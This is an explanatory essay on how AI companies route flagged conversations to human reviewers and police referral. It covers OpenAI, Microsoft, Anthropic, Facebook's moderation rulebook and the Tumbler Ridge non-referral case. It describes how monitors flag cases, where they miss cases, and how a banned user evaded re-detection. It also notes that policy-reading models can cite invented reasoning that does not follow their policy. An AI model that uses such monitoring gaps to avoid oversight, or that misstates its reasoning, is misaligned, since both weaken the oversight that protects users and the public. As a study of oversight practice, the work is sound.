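# Human Reviewers in AI Safeguards: Judgment Inside Rule-Based Escalation

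## How a rule-based safeguard comes to rest on human judgment

Companies that offer AI models such as ChatGPT to the public use safeguards, which are measures that detect, block or report harmful use of a model or harmful actions by it. Software that runs on every conversation does most of this work. Human reviewers, usually in a "trust and safety" department, read the few conversations the software flags and decide what should happen next. The steps that take a flagged case from an automatic check to one or more reviewers are called an escalation path.

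The software comes in two kinds, rules and learned classifiers. A rule is an explicit condition that anyone can read and a program can apply, such as a blocklist of forbidden terms or a limit on the number of requests per minute. Hash matching is also a rule. A program computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of an uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of files already identified as illegal. A learned classifier is a model trained on examples, or a language model given a policy text, that sorts cases into categories. It can sort material that nobody has seen before, but nobody can work out its answer to a new case just by reading the model, as they could by reading a blocklist.

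Child protection shows the division of labour well. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends hash matching for known abuse images and classifiers for new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *System Trust and Reporting* that it sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Hash matching, which is rule-based, produced 12,614 of them, or about five in six, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018.

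Rules work much less well for violence, because no database of known threats could do the same job. The same sentence about killing a neighbour can come from a novelist, someone in a passing rage, or someone with a plan. A blocklist that caught the person with a plan would also catch the other two. Developers therefore use learned classifiers to find such conversations and reviewers to decide what they mean.

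### The path OpenAI published

A detailed public account of such a path is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post of 28 April. It appeared days after Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised for not alerting police to the account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, as Futurism reported in *Too Little, Too Late*. To see what each step involves, suppose that a man complains to ChatGPT for several evenings about a former manager, asks how one would find out where somebody parks, and adds that it is all for a crime novel. (The case is invented.)

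The first step is detection, for which OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems". Hash matching and blocklists are rules, while the classifiers and reasoning models are learned. The man has uploaded no known file and used no forbidden word, so neither rule flags him. If anything does, it is a learned model that has detected a pattern across several evenings.

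That model also determines which conversations human reviewers see. In its account of how it combats child exploitation, OpenAI states that internal expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". The company also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. But the only person in a private chatbot conversation is the user, who is unlikely to report himself, so a conversation that the classifier passes over will in most cases reach no reviewer. Letting a harmful case through is called a miss, and acting against a harmless one is called a false alarm.

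Trained staff then review the flagged content, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer has to judge both, which in the invented case means deciding whether the novel exists. The published usage policies prohibit threats and violence but contain no guidance on that question. Companies normally have an enforcement guideline, a longer internal document that explains how to apply the published policy. OpenAI refers to "policies and protocols" on which it trains its reviewers, but its post does not include the protocols.

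It is a little unclear how many flags a person sees. According to the April post, every flagged account or conversation goes to trained personnel. On its content-moderation page, updated six days later, OpenAI wrote only that "our team may review flagged content". Both statements could be accurate, since the second covers everything from search results to forum posts and the first is mainly about violence, but an outsider cannot tell from them which flags are handled by software alone.

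The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, find a violation, or pass it up for more detailed human review. For a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, which may include closing the user's other accounts and watching for new ones. Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk "using structured criteria". These criteria, which OpenAI has not published, are the closest thing to a rule in the human part of the process, but someone must still decide whether each one fits the man and his parking question.

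The final step in escalation is referral, a decision to report a user to the police or another outside authority. OpenAI's test is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. A checklist of those three things would have been close to a rule, since two people working separately could apply it with similar results. OpenAI has understandably chosen not to rely on one, so the decision depends more on the judgment of whoever makes it.

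OpenAI has also changed the wording of the test. In August 2025, it described "a small team trained on our usage policies" which "may refer" a case involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). By April 2026, it had replaced "may refer" with "we notify", removed "serious physical" and added "credible". The later test looks broader on paper, but the published numbers do not show whether reviewers decide differently under it. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not give the number of conversations from which the referrals came.

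Finally, a user can appeal. In the April post, OpenAI promises to review appeals against enforcement decisions, and on the content-moderation page it says that it "may reassess" and will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. It does not specify in either place whether a second reviewer handles the appeal or the first one looks again. Appeals can reveal false alarms, since a banned novelist has every reason to complain. They are nearly useless for finding misses, because nobody appeals against a dismissal, and the manager in the car park does not even know that there was a case.

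OpenAI has since added automatic steps to this path. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The October announcement also introduced more cautious answers after "warning signs" in recent chats, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define the term. When someone requests child abuse material, ChatGPT stops the conversation and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, but permanent closure follows only after "a separate review", according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI seems to be automating the light, reversible sanctions and leaving the heavy ones for further review.

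Learned models also affect which cases reviewers see and in what order. Kumari reported in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that a new OpenAI classifier assigns risk scores to help reviewers choose which images to examine first. In the company's early internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Each remaining image was therefore nearly twice as likely to be abusive, as OpenAI also reported. Reviewers in such a system see a different mix of cases than before, even though their instructions have not changed.

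### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and has its own system for detecting abuse by customers. Microsoft says neural classification models first sort text into categories such as hate, sexual content and violence. Other algorithms and heuristics then score each customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts to get around the safeguards suggest intent. After that, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the models' answers for review.

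Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft uses an AI model as the default reviewer. It brings in an employee only when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex context, or when no automated review is available. The employee confirms or corrects the result using "predefined guidelines and policies". If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access.

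This arrangement is fairly recent. In July 2024, *Abuse Monitoring human review location* (Egle, 2024), a customer's question, quoted the documentation then in force, under which authorised employees "may assess the flagged content". The quoted passage did not mention an AI reviewer. Microsoft's change log dates the addition of AI review to 18 November 2024. The change improved privacy by reducing the number of strangers who read customers' text. It also means that reviewers now receive the cases the model is unsure about, while cases it decides confidently but wrongly have no obvious route to them.

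Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to turn off human review. Microsoft cautions that detection "may be less accurate" without it. So the company believes that its reviewers improve accuracy, and it may well be right, but it has not given a figure for the improvement.

Anthropic has published less about the order of its steps than about their totals. Its help page lists grounds for a ban, including repeated policy violations, creating an account from an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service. It also directs banned users to a form so that the Safeguards team can investigate further. The totals for two half-years are below.

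| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Upheld share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The counts come from Anthropic's figures for 2025 and its July 2026 update, and the last column is calculated from them by division. That column tripled, but it is not an error rate, because only about 3.5 appeals came in for every 100 bans in either period and the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Anthropic does not separate bans by ground, or bans by software from bans by people. There were 11.4 million bans in six months, or about 63,000 a day, so it is very unlikely that people reviewed more than a small share of them. The figures may therefore reflect a classifier's mistakes that reviewers corrected, but not the reviewers' own mistakes.

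Human reviewers make some of the most serious decisions at Anthropic. In a Florida case from October 2026, a woman had been using Claude as a diary. Software flagged an entry and passed it to a reviewer, who judged it a credible threat and reported it to the police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. She now faces a charge of making a written threat. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two such referrals by the company within six weeks and complained that it had published no threshold for either.

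### Unmodeled judgment

In each of these paths the last word on a hard case belongs to a decision step about which the public knows very little. An unmodeled judgment is a decision step on which a safeguard depends but for which nobody has stated how it decides or measured how often it errs. One can write the safeguard as a function S of a case x:

S(x) = R(x), if the case is clear

S(x) = J(x, r, t, g), if it is not

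R is the rule. J is the human decision, which depends on the case, the reviewer r, the time t at which the case comes up, and the guideline g in force at that time. Anyone who has read the rule can predict R, but predicting J also requires knowing who was on shift, how their day had gone, and which version of the guideline they were using. The real systems are somewhat less rule-based than the formula suggests, because at OpenAI and Microsoft a learned classifier does much of the sorting of cases into clear and unclear.

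"Unmodeled" describes what people know about a decision, not its quality, so an unmodeled reviewer may be superb. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic may also have internal error rates for their reviewers. If they have specified and measured a reviewer's judgment, it is unmodeled only to outsiders. But none of them gives an error rate in its account of the escalation path.

How much could this matter, if people decide so few cases? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and its automatic checks escalate 1,000 of them. The checks settle the other 999,000 and get 0.01% wrong, which makes about 100 errors. The reviewers get 10% of their 1,000 wrong, which makes another 100. Half of all the errors then arise in 0.1% of the traffic. The result moves with the assumptions:

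| Automatic error rate (invented) | Reviewer error rate (invented) | Automatic errors | Reviewer errors | Reviewers' share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 999 | 100 | 9% |

As the last row shows, the point depends on the automatic checks being very good at the easy cases. If they are merely decent, there are so many easy cases that the errors on them far outnumber the reviewers' errors. The example doesn't show that people are worse than software, because the reviewers have the thousand hardest cases, and a classifier might have got 300 of those wrong. It does show that a safeguard can be 99.99% accurate on nearly everything it handles while half its errors come from a step that nobody has measured. Those errors are also likely to be the more harmful ones, since this step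 ends in a ban, a police visit or a dismissed warning.

It is unclear whether sending a case to a person makes a safeguard easier to inspect or only moves the opaque part elsewhere. A reviewer can write down reasons, answer a colleague's questions and testify in court, none of which a classifier can do in the same sense. But an auditor can run a classifier over ten thousand old cases in an afternoon and count its mistakes, while a reviewer who knows the cases are a test may not decide them as she would on a normal shift. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027 with "meaningful findings about how we identify, review, and respond" to harmful content. As Rijo observed, the company has not listed the metrics the report will contain, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

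## How reviewers turn a written policy into a decision

OpenAI's reviewers refer a user to the police when they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Suppose two of them read the chats of the man who asks how to find out where somebody parks. They could agree about everything he typed and still disagree about the referral, because one takes "imminent" to mean within a day or so and the other, before anyone else is likely to step in. The policy's wording fits both readings, so the reviewers have to settle the case on some other basis.

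The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why this happens in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe where competent speakers can disagree, which Hart called "open texture". He thought drafters could not eliminate the fringe, partly because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park but never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

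"Imminent and credible risk" has a core too. It includes a user who writes that he has loaded a gun and is driving to his ex-wife's house, but not one who wants to strangle his printer. The man with the parking question is in the fringe on nearly every word. "Credible" might mean that he is sincere or that he is able to do it, and "risk" doesn't specify a probability. More facts about him would help, but someone would still have to decide how many innocent users, such as novelists, the police should visit to stop one attack.

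Lawyers say a drafter chooses between a rule, such as "do not exceed 65 miles per hour," and a standard, such as "do not drive too fast." With a rule, the drafter makes most of the decision in advance, and the police officer needs only a speed reading. The speed limit is easy to apply and predictable, but it catches a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. A standard lets a good officer judge both drivers correctly, but it also lets a prejudiced officer act on that prejudice. OpenAI's referral test is a standard, a blocklist is a rule, and most of the material reviewers work from lies somewhere between the two.

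### What companies add to the published policy

The main addition is the enforcement guideline, with its definitions and exceptions. Facebook once had one for threats. Jud Hoffman, its global policy manager at the time, described a four-part test: time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three, reviewers removed it, and the company notified the authorities where appropriate. This is close to the checklist that OpenAI has chosen not to rely on. The man in the example has a target and arguably a place, which is only two of the four, so he would pass as harmless. Any two reviewers would probably reach that result whether or not he was planning an attack.

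Worked examples show reviewers how to apply the definitions. A version of Facebook's guideline that leaked from oDesk, a contractor whose workers reviewed posts for the company, listed a threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party as credible and a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve as not credible. The second threat also has a method, a target and a time, and it fails only because the guideline excluded threats that are impossible to carry out. Reviewers must judge for themselves what is impossible. Hart had anticipated this problem. He argued that instructions for interpreting a rule also use general words, which have borderline cases of their own, so a guideline can reduce doubt but not remove it.

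Precedents, meaning decisions in earlier cases, usually enter the guideline after something has gone wrong. In 2007, YouTube removed an untitled video of a man being beaten because it banned graphic violence. Journalists and protesters then explained that an Egyptian activist had posted the video to document police abuse. YouTube restored it, and Nicole Wong, the lawyer who oversaw such decisions, recalled that her team had to write another exception to the rule. OpenAI likewise changed its referral criteria after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Such changes help reviewers only with later cases.

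Senior sign-off brings in someone who knows what the company wants and what it has decided recently, without adding any text to the policy. Facebook had three tiers of reviewers. Contractors handled most posts, and supervisors handled threats, suicide risks and posts on which two contractors had disagreed. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters sat above them. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small moderation model, escalation and policy teams can allow for unusual cases because they understand the platform owner's priorities, but they are slow and can handle only a tiny fraction of decisions. Companies mostly allow frontline reviewers no discretion and give them policies meant to work as "black and white codes".

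The staff who decide OpenAI referrals do work much more like that of reviewers in Facebook's upper tiers than that of the contractors at the bottom. Most of the public record is about those contractors, but it is still the best available evidence of how a company turns a policy into instructions.

### Facebook's rulebook

Facebook began with broad standards. Its original hate speech policy, quoted in the Cato Institute's guide to content moderation, prohibited content that was "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". Charlotte Willner, who reviewed posts there before 2009, recalled that her training amounted to removing whatever made her feel bad. In 2009 her husband, Dave Willner, replaced this approach with a draft of about 15,000 words. He reasoned that forty college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on what is racist, so he looked for features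 that anyone could see. He explained that reviewers can consistently remove photographs of orange hats but not photographs of ugly clothes. The same approach produced a line in the leaked guideline that allowed crushed heads as long as no insides were showing.

An episode in India around 2010 suggests he had a point. Facebook gave new reviewers there a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two, the team was taking down pictures of open-mouthed kissing. Headquarters counted these as errors, although the reviewers had followed the last instruction. This is one company's recollection, not an experiment, but the contrast is useful because the list and the open instruction were on the same page.

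Detailed guidelines can also go wrong. In June 2017 ProPublica reported on internal Facebook documents containing hundreds of rules, including several on which groups to protect from hate speech. Race and sex were protected categories but age was not, and a group lost protection if an unprotected trait helped to define it. Reviewers therefore had to protect "white men" but not "black children". Under the same logic, they left up a call to violence by Clay Higgins, a US congressman, because it targeted "radicalized" Muslims rather than all Muslims, but removed a post in which the poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist. Probably nobody at Facebook wanted these results, which came from combining definitions that each looked sensible alone. After the report, the company made age a protected category, which extended protection to black children but not to poor children.

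More of Facebook's rulebook became public in 2018. The company published its enforcement guidelines in April, and in December the *New York Times* reported on more than 1,400 pages that an employee had leaked.

ProPublica also tested how well reviewers followed the guidelines. Readers sent in more than 900 posts, and later in 2017 ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. In each case the sender thought a reviewer had made a mistake, usually by leaving hate speech up.

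| Facebook's answer | Posts |
|---|---|
| The reviewers made a mistake | 22 |
| The decision was right | 19 |
| The post broke the rules, but no reviewer had judged it | 6 |
| Not enough information | 2 |

Facebook thus admitted error in 22 (54%) of the 41 cases where reviewers had ruled and the company took a position. This figure is not an error rate, because people had chosen posts whose outcomes they objected to, and Facebook was assessing its own decisions. In its reply to the test, *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, Facebook pointed out that it deleted around 66,000 posts a week after hate speech reports.

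The breakdown separates two failures that a user cannot tell apart. In the 22 cases, the reviewer had departed from the guideline. In one of them, a reviewer approved a picture whose caption said the only good Muslim is a dead one, although Facebook had removed a post reading "Death to the Muslims". In the 19 cases, Facebook maintained that the reviewer had followed the guideline, which would place any fault in the guideline itself. One of these, a picture mocking a black man with a bucket of fried chicken on his head, stayed up because it contained no "specific attack" on a protected group. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the guidelines were sometimes blunter than the company would like because reviewers had to apply them consistently across regions and cultures. Better training could have prevented many of the 22 errors, but in the 19 cases it would only have made reviewers reach the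 same unpopular decisions more consistently.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* describes a recent parallel to the six unjudged posts. Facebook's rejections of the group's reports arrived in strikingly regular time patterns. The group suspects that some reports may have expired at a deadline without anyone assessing them, though it could not establish this.

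### What has changed since

Companies now publish much more of what they once kept secret. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts the words in four platforms' current policies and divides them into descriptions of prohibited categories, reasons for prohibiting them, and details of enforcement.

| Platform | Words in the policy | Share taken up by enforcement details (calculated) |
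|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 81% |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 55% |
| X | 9,412 | 67% |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 40% |

Details make up about four-fifths of the policy text at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so outsiders can now check many decisions that ProPublica had to ask about. Disclosure is still uneven across companies. Majumdar and colleagues note that Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. OpenAI does not publish its referral criteria, so its disclosure is roughly where Facebook's was before 2018.

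A company can also change how it enforces a policy. Human Rights Myanmar links a sharp fall in Facebook's proactive moderation to the "more speech, fewer mistakes" approach that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more violations, and a company has to decide which error it minds more, however carefully it drafts the policy.

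### When detail helps

Detailed guidelines make reviewers more alike but misfire on cases nobody foresaw. Open standards can fit such cases, at the price of letting reviewers diverge. Which is better depends largely on how many unforeseen cases arrive. Let p be the share of cases that the guideline's drafters did not foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers with a detailed guideline get 2% of the foreseen cases wrong and 60% of the unforeseen ones, while reviewers with an open standard get 12% of both wrong. The guideline produces fewer errors as long as

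0.02(1 − p) + 0.60p < 0.12

which holds when p is below about 17%. If one case in twenty is unforeseen, the guideline gives an error rate of 4.9% against the standard's 12%. If half of them are, its error rate is 31%.

A platform that reviews a million ordinary posts is probably well below the threshold, and Willner's orange hats make sense there. But each step of an escalation path passes on the cases it could not settle, so the share of unforeseen cases rises at each step. Reviewers at the last step may well be right to work from a standard. They then have to accept more disagreement among themselves, and 12% is an optimistic guess if nobody has measured it.

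One compromise is to keep the detailed guideline but let reviewers depart from it if they write down why. Drafters can then use these explanations to find where the guideline fails. This works only if someone reads the explanations and reviewers do not fear that a departure will count against them.

### Models that read the policy

Companies can also give the policy text to a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models take a policy supplied by the user and reason from it to a label. OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects and for harms with too few examples to train an ordinary classifier. A company can change the policy and apply the new version the same day, without retraining the model or human reviewers.

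OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples close to the boundary, advice that would have been familiar to Willner. Policy writers should avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and should state which policy wins when two conflict. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, works best. To stay within that range, a company with Meta's rulebook would have to split it into dozens of pieces.

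They still make plenty of mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and had to match the reference label under every one of them. The larger safeguard model managed this for 46.3% of texts. OpenAI's internal model for the same job, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. The scoring is harsh, since one wrong label spoils the whole text. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would also score about 46%. (The five is an assumption.)

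OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model reasoning from the policy. This may be because the examples reflect thousands of small decisions about borderline cases that nobody wrote into the policy.

Majumdar and colleagues compared people and models more directly. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 drawn at random. Two of the researchers separately labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. Several models then labelled the same posts, given varying amounts of the policy. The models' enforcement details came from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels, because the human moderators' rules were not public. The comparison is therefore not exact, and the human labels came from researchers, not working moderators.

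With only the category descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the people did. Adding the details roughly halved the models' flagging rates and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 on the random posts. People had judged 27 of those 1,000 posts harmful, and the published rates imply that the model found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. With so few harmful posts, changing two or three labels would shift these scores noticeably, but every model did better with the details.

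The researchers also had Gemini 3.5 work from past decisions alone, without the rules. It scored 0.59, almost exactly the same as with the rules, at roughly three times the cost and time. At least for this model and these posts, past decisions provided about as much guidance as the rules did.

The models still disagreed on some posts when given the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to justify their labels by citing the policy's 177 rules. The two models cited much the same rules when their labels matched and different ones when they didn't. For example, Gemma 4 would call a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 would call it safe and cite an exception. This is similar to the disagreement among reviewers over "imminent". A cited rule is weak evidence of how a model reached its label, since OpenAI warns that its safeguard models'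 reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy they were given.

People given identical instructions also disagree. In *PAM* (2025), a project to train moderation filters for particular policies, human annotators and models worked from the same specifications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the humans scored 0.63 with each other on a policy limiting content for under-13s and 0.58 on one restricting medical advice.

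People and models also seem to struggle with the same kinds of cases. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, gave 1,854 people and six reasoning models a hate speech policy based on X's. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose the one more likely to break the policy. When both posts contained the same slur, so the slur alone could not settle the choice, people took 31% longer and the models produced between 51% and 306% more reasoning text. Human time and model effort were only weakly correlated on individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19), but strongly correlated when averaged over types of language (0.85 to 0.93). The task had no right answers, so the experiment measured effort rather than correctness. The results suggest that some of the difficulty lies in the cases themselves, as Hart would have expected, and that replacing human reviewers with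 models will not remove it.

Slurs illustrate the problem because their meaning depends so much on the speaker. Hoffman recalled that Facebook could not simply ban the most notorious racial slur because many black Americans use it among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, still treats it as an open question whether such models follow their own stated policies on reclaimed slurs.

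*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and a sense of a community's values, because AI "can only look backward". This is somewhat overstated, since a company can quickly rewrite the policy its model reads. But someone has to notice a new kind of case and decide how the company wants to handle it before the company can update the policy. OpenAI's guide recommends sending ambiguous cases to manual review, so a person would probably review the man's parking question anyway.

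## The 2025 decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers handled a ChatGPT account that software had flagged. It belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. The decision not to tell the police has probably attracted more reporting and litigation than any other referral decision by an AI company, but the public still doesn't know who made it.

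### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. The automated system flagged her account for human review. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed her posts, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that she had broken its usage policies but did not meet the threshold for referral to the police.

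The shooter then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter of 26 February that OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary did not say whether the automatic checks had flagged anything in it. This failure was separate from the referral decision, but it made the consequences of that decision worse. A ban without a referral protects people only while the user stays away, and after the shooter returned unnoticed, OpenAI was no longer watching someone its own staff had worried about.

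On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Eight victims died, or nine people including her. Reports can seem to conflict because six victims were children and six, including the educational assistant but not the half-brother, died at the school. In a news release, the Government of British Columbia (2026) wrongly placed all eight deaths at the school. The number of injured is less certain. The Decoder gives at least 25, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives around two dozen.

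OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. This is one of the few steps in the case that someone outside the company has confirmed.

### OpenAI's explanation

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety executives to Ottawa on 24 February and were disappointed by the meeting. "Internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake," Solomon said afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Canadian officials express disappointment to OpenAI representatives in wake of school shooting*. Two days later, O'Leary wrote in her letter that, based on what OpenAI could see when it banned the account, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

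In April, Sam Altman published an apology in the local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier at the time, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI's post of 28 April described its review path and referral test without mentioning Tumbler Ridge. The company has expressed regret about the result, but O'Leary did not concede that anyone had misapplied the threshold in force in June 2025.

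### Credible, imminent or both

Small differences in how people describe that threshold are important. OpenAI first said publicly that it had found no credible or imminent threat, as paraphrased in Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. That wording means the company thought she was neither a credible danger nor an imminent one. O'Leary's letter uses "and" instead of "or", so staff could have thought she was a credible danger and still declined to call the police because nothing suggested that she would act soon.

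British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, describes a dispute that fits the second reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold" for "credible and imminent" threats. If so, the reviewers and leaders may have agreed about what the user had typed, and even about how dangerous she was, but disagreed about whether the threat was "imminent", a word that leaves room for judgment.

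The attack came about eight months after the flag, and few people would call that imminent. Whoever decided in June 2025 not to report the account may therefore have applied the threshold correctly. If so, the fault lay mainly in the threshold, and better reviewer training would not have changed the decision.

"Planning", the word in O'Leary's letter, differs in a similar way from "risk", the word a spokeswoman used to describe the threshold to the *Journal*. A reviewer can look for planning in the text of a chat, but assessing risk requires a judgment about the person, who may be dangerous without ever typing a plan. A reviewer who looks for planning will therefore pass over some users whom a reviewer assessing risk would refer.

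### Who had the last word

OpenAI, the press and the plaintiffs give different accounts of the decision, based on different kinds of evidence.

| Account | Who wanted a referral | Who decided against it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not named | The company's own statements |
| *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by The Decoder | Some of about a dozen staff | Management | Anonymous sources |
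| Lawsuits of 2 September, as reported by Bond | The Intelligence and Investigations team | Chris Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Allegation "on information and belief" |
| British Columbia's lawsuit, as reported by Tom's Hardware | The reviewers | Company leadership | Allegation in a complaint |

The press account does not establish who made the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on the same *Journal* report, writes that the dozen staff debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities, which makes it sound like the group's own decision. It is also unclear how the staff divided, since "some" of a dozen could be two people or ten. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*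 (2026). Even if the other ten disagreed, the view of those two should probably have counted for more if they had read the chats closely and the others had only heard about them.

In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman for failing to notify the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed another thirty complaints, which added the allegation that the team led by Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, overruled the investigators. His team handles public relations and public policy. The plaintiffs allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet show it from their own knowledge. Lehane is not a defendant.

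OpenAI denies it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon does not name who made the decision.

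According to Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, British Columbia alleges only that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused. So even if Kwon is entirely right about Lehane, someone more senior may still have overruled the reviewers. Weichel notes that the province's allegations have not been proven in court.

For the safeguard, the reviewers being overruled matters more than who overruled them. OpenAI's public description of its escalation process does not explain what happens when reviewers want a referral and an executive does not. Requiring senior sign-off lets the company's interests influence the decision, and the plaintiffs argue that those interests should not have been considered. An executive might also have had good reasons to overrule the reviewers, such as knowing how many similar cases had come to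 nothing. It is hard to tell whether the decision was sound or self-interested without a written record of the reasons.

### The later criteria

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria, which are now more flexible about target, means and timing. She acknowledged that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

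Reporters asked OpenAI when the new criteria took effect and got no answer, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The letter is dated sixteen days after the shooting, so "several months ago" implies that they took effect before the shooting. OpenAI therefore probably had criteria for some part of the winter under which Van Rootselaar's account warranted a referral. It also had her conversations, which it later gave to the RCMP. But the case was closed, and nobody seems to have reopened it.

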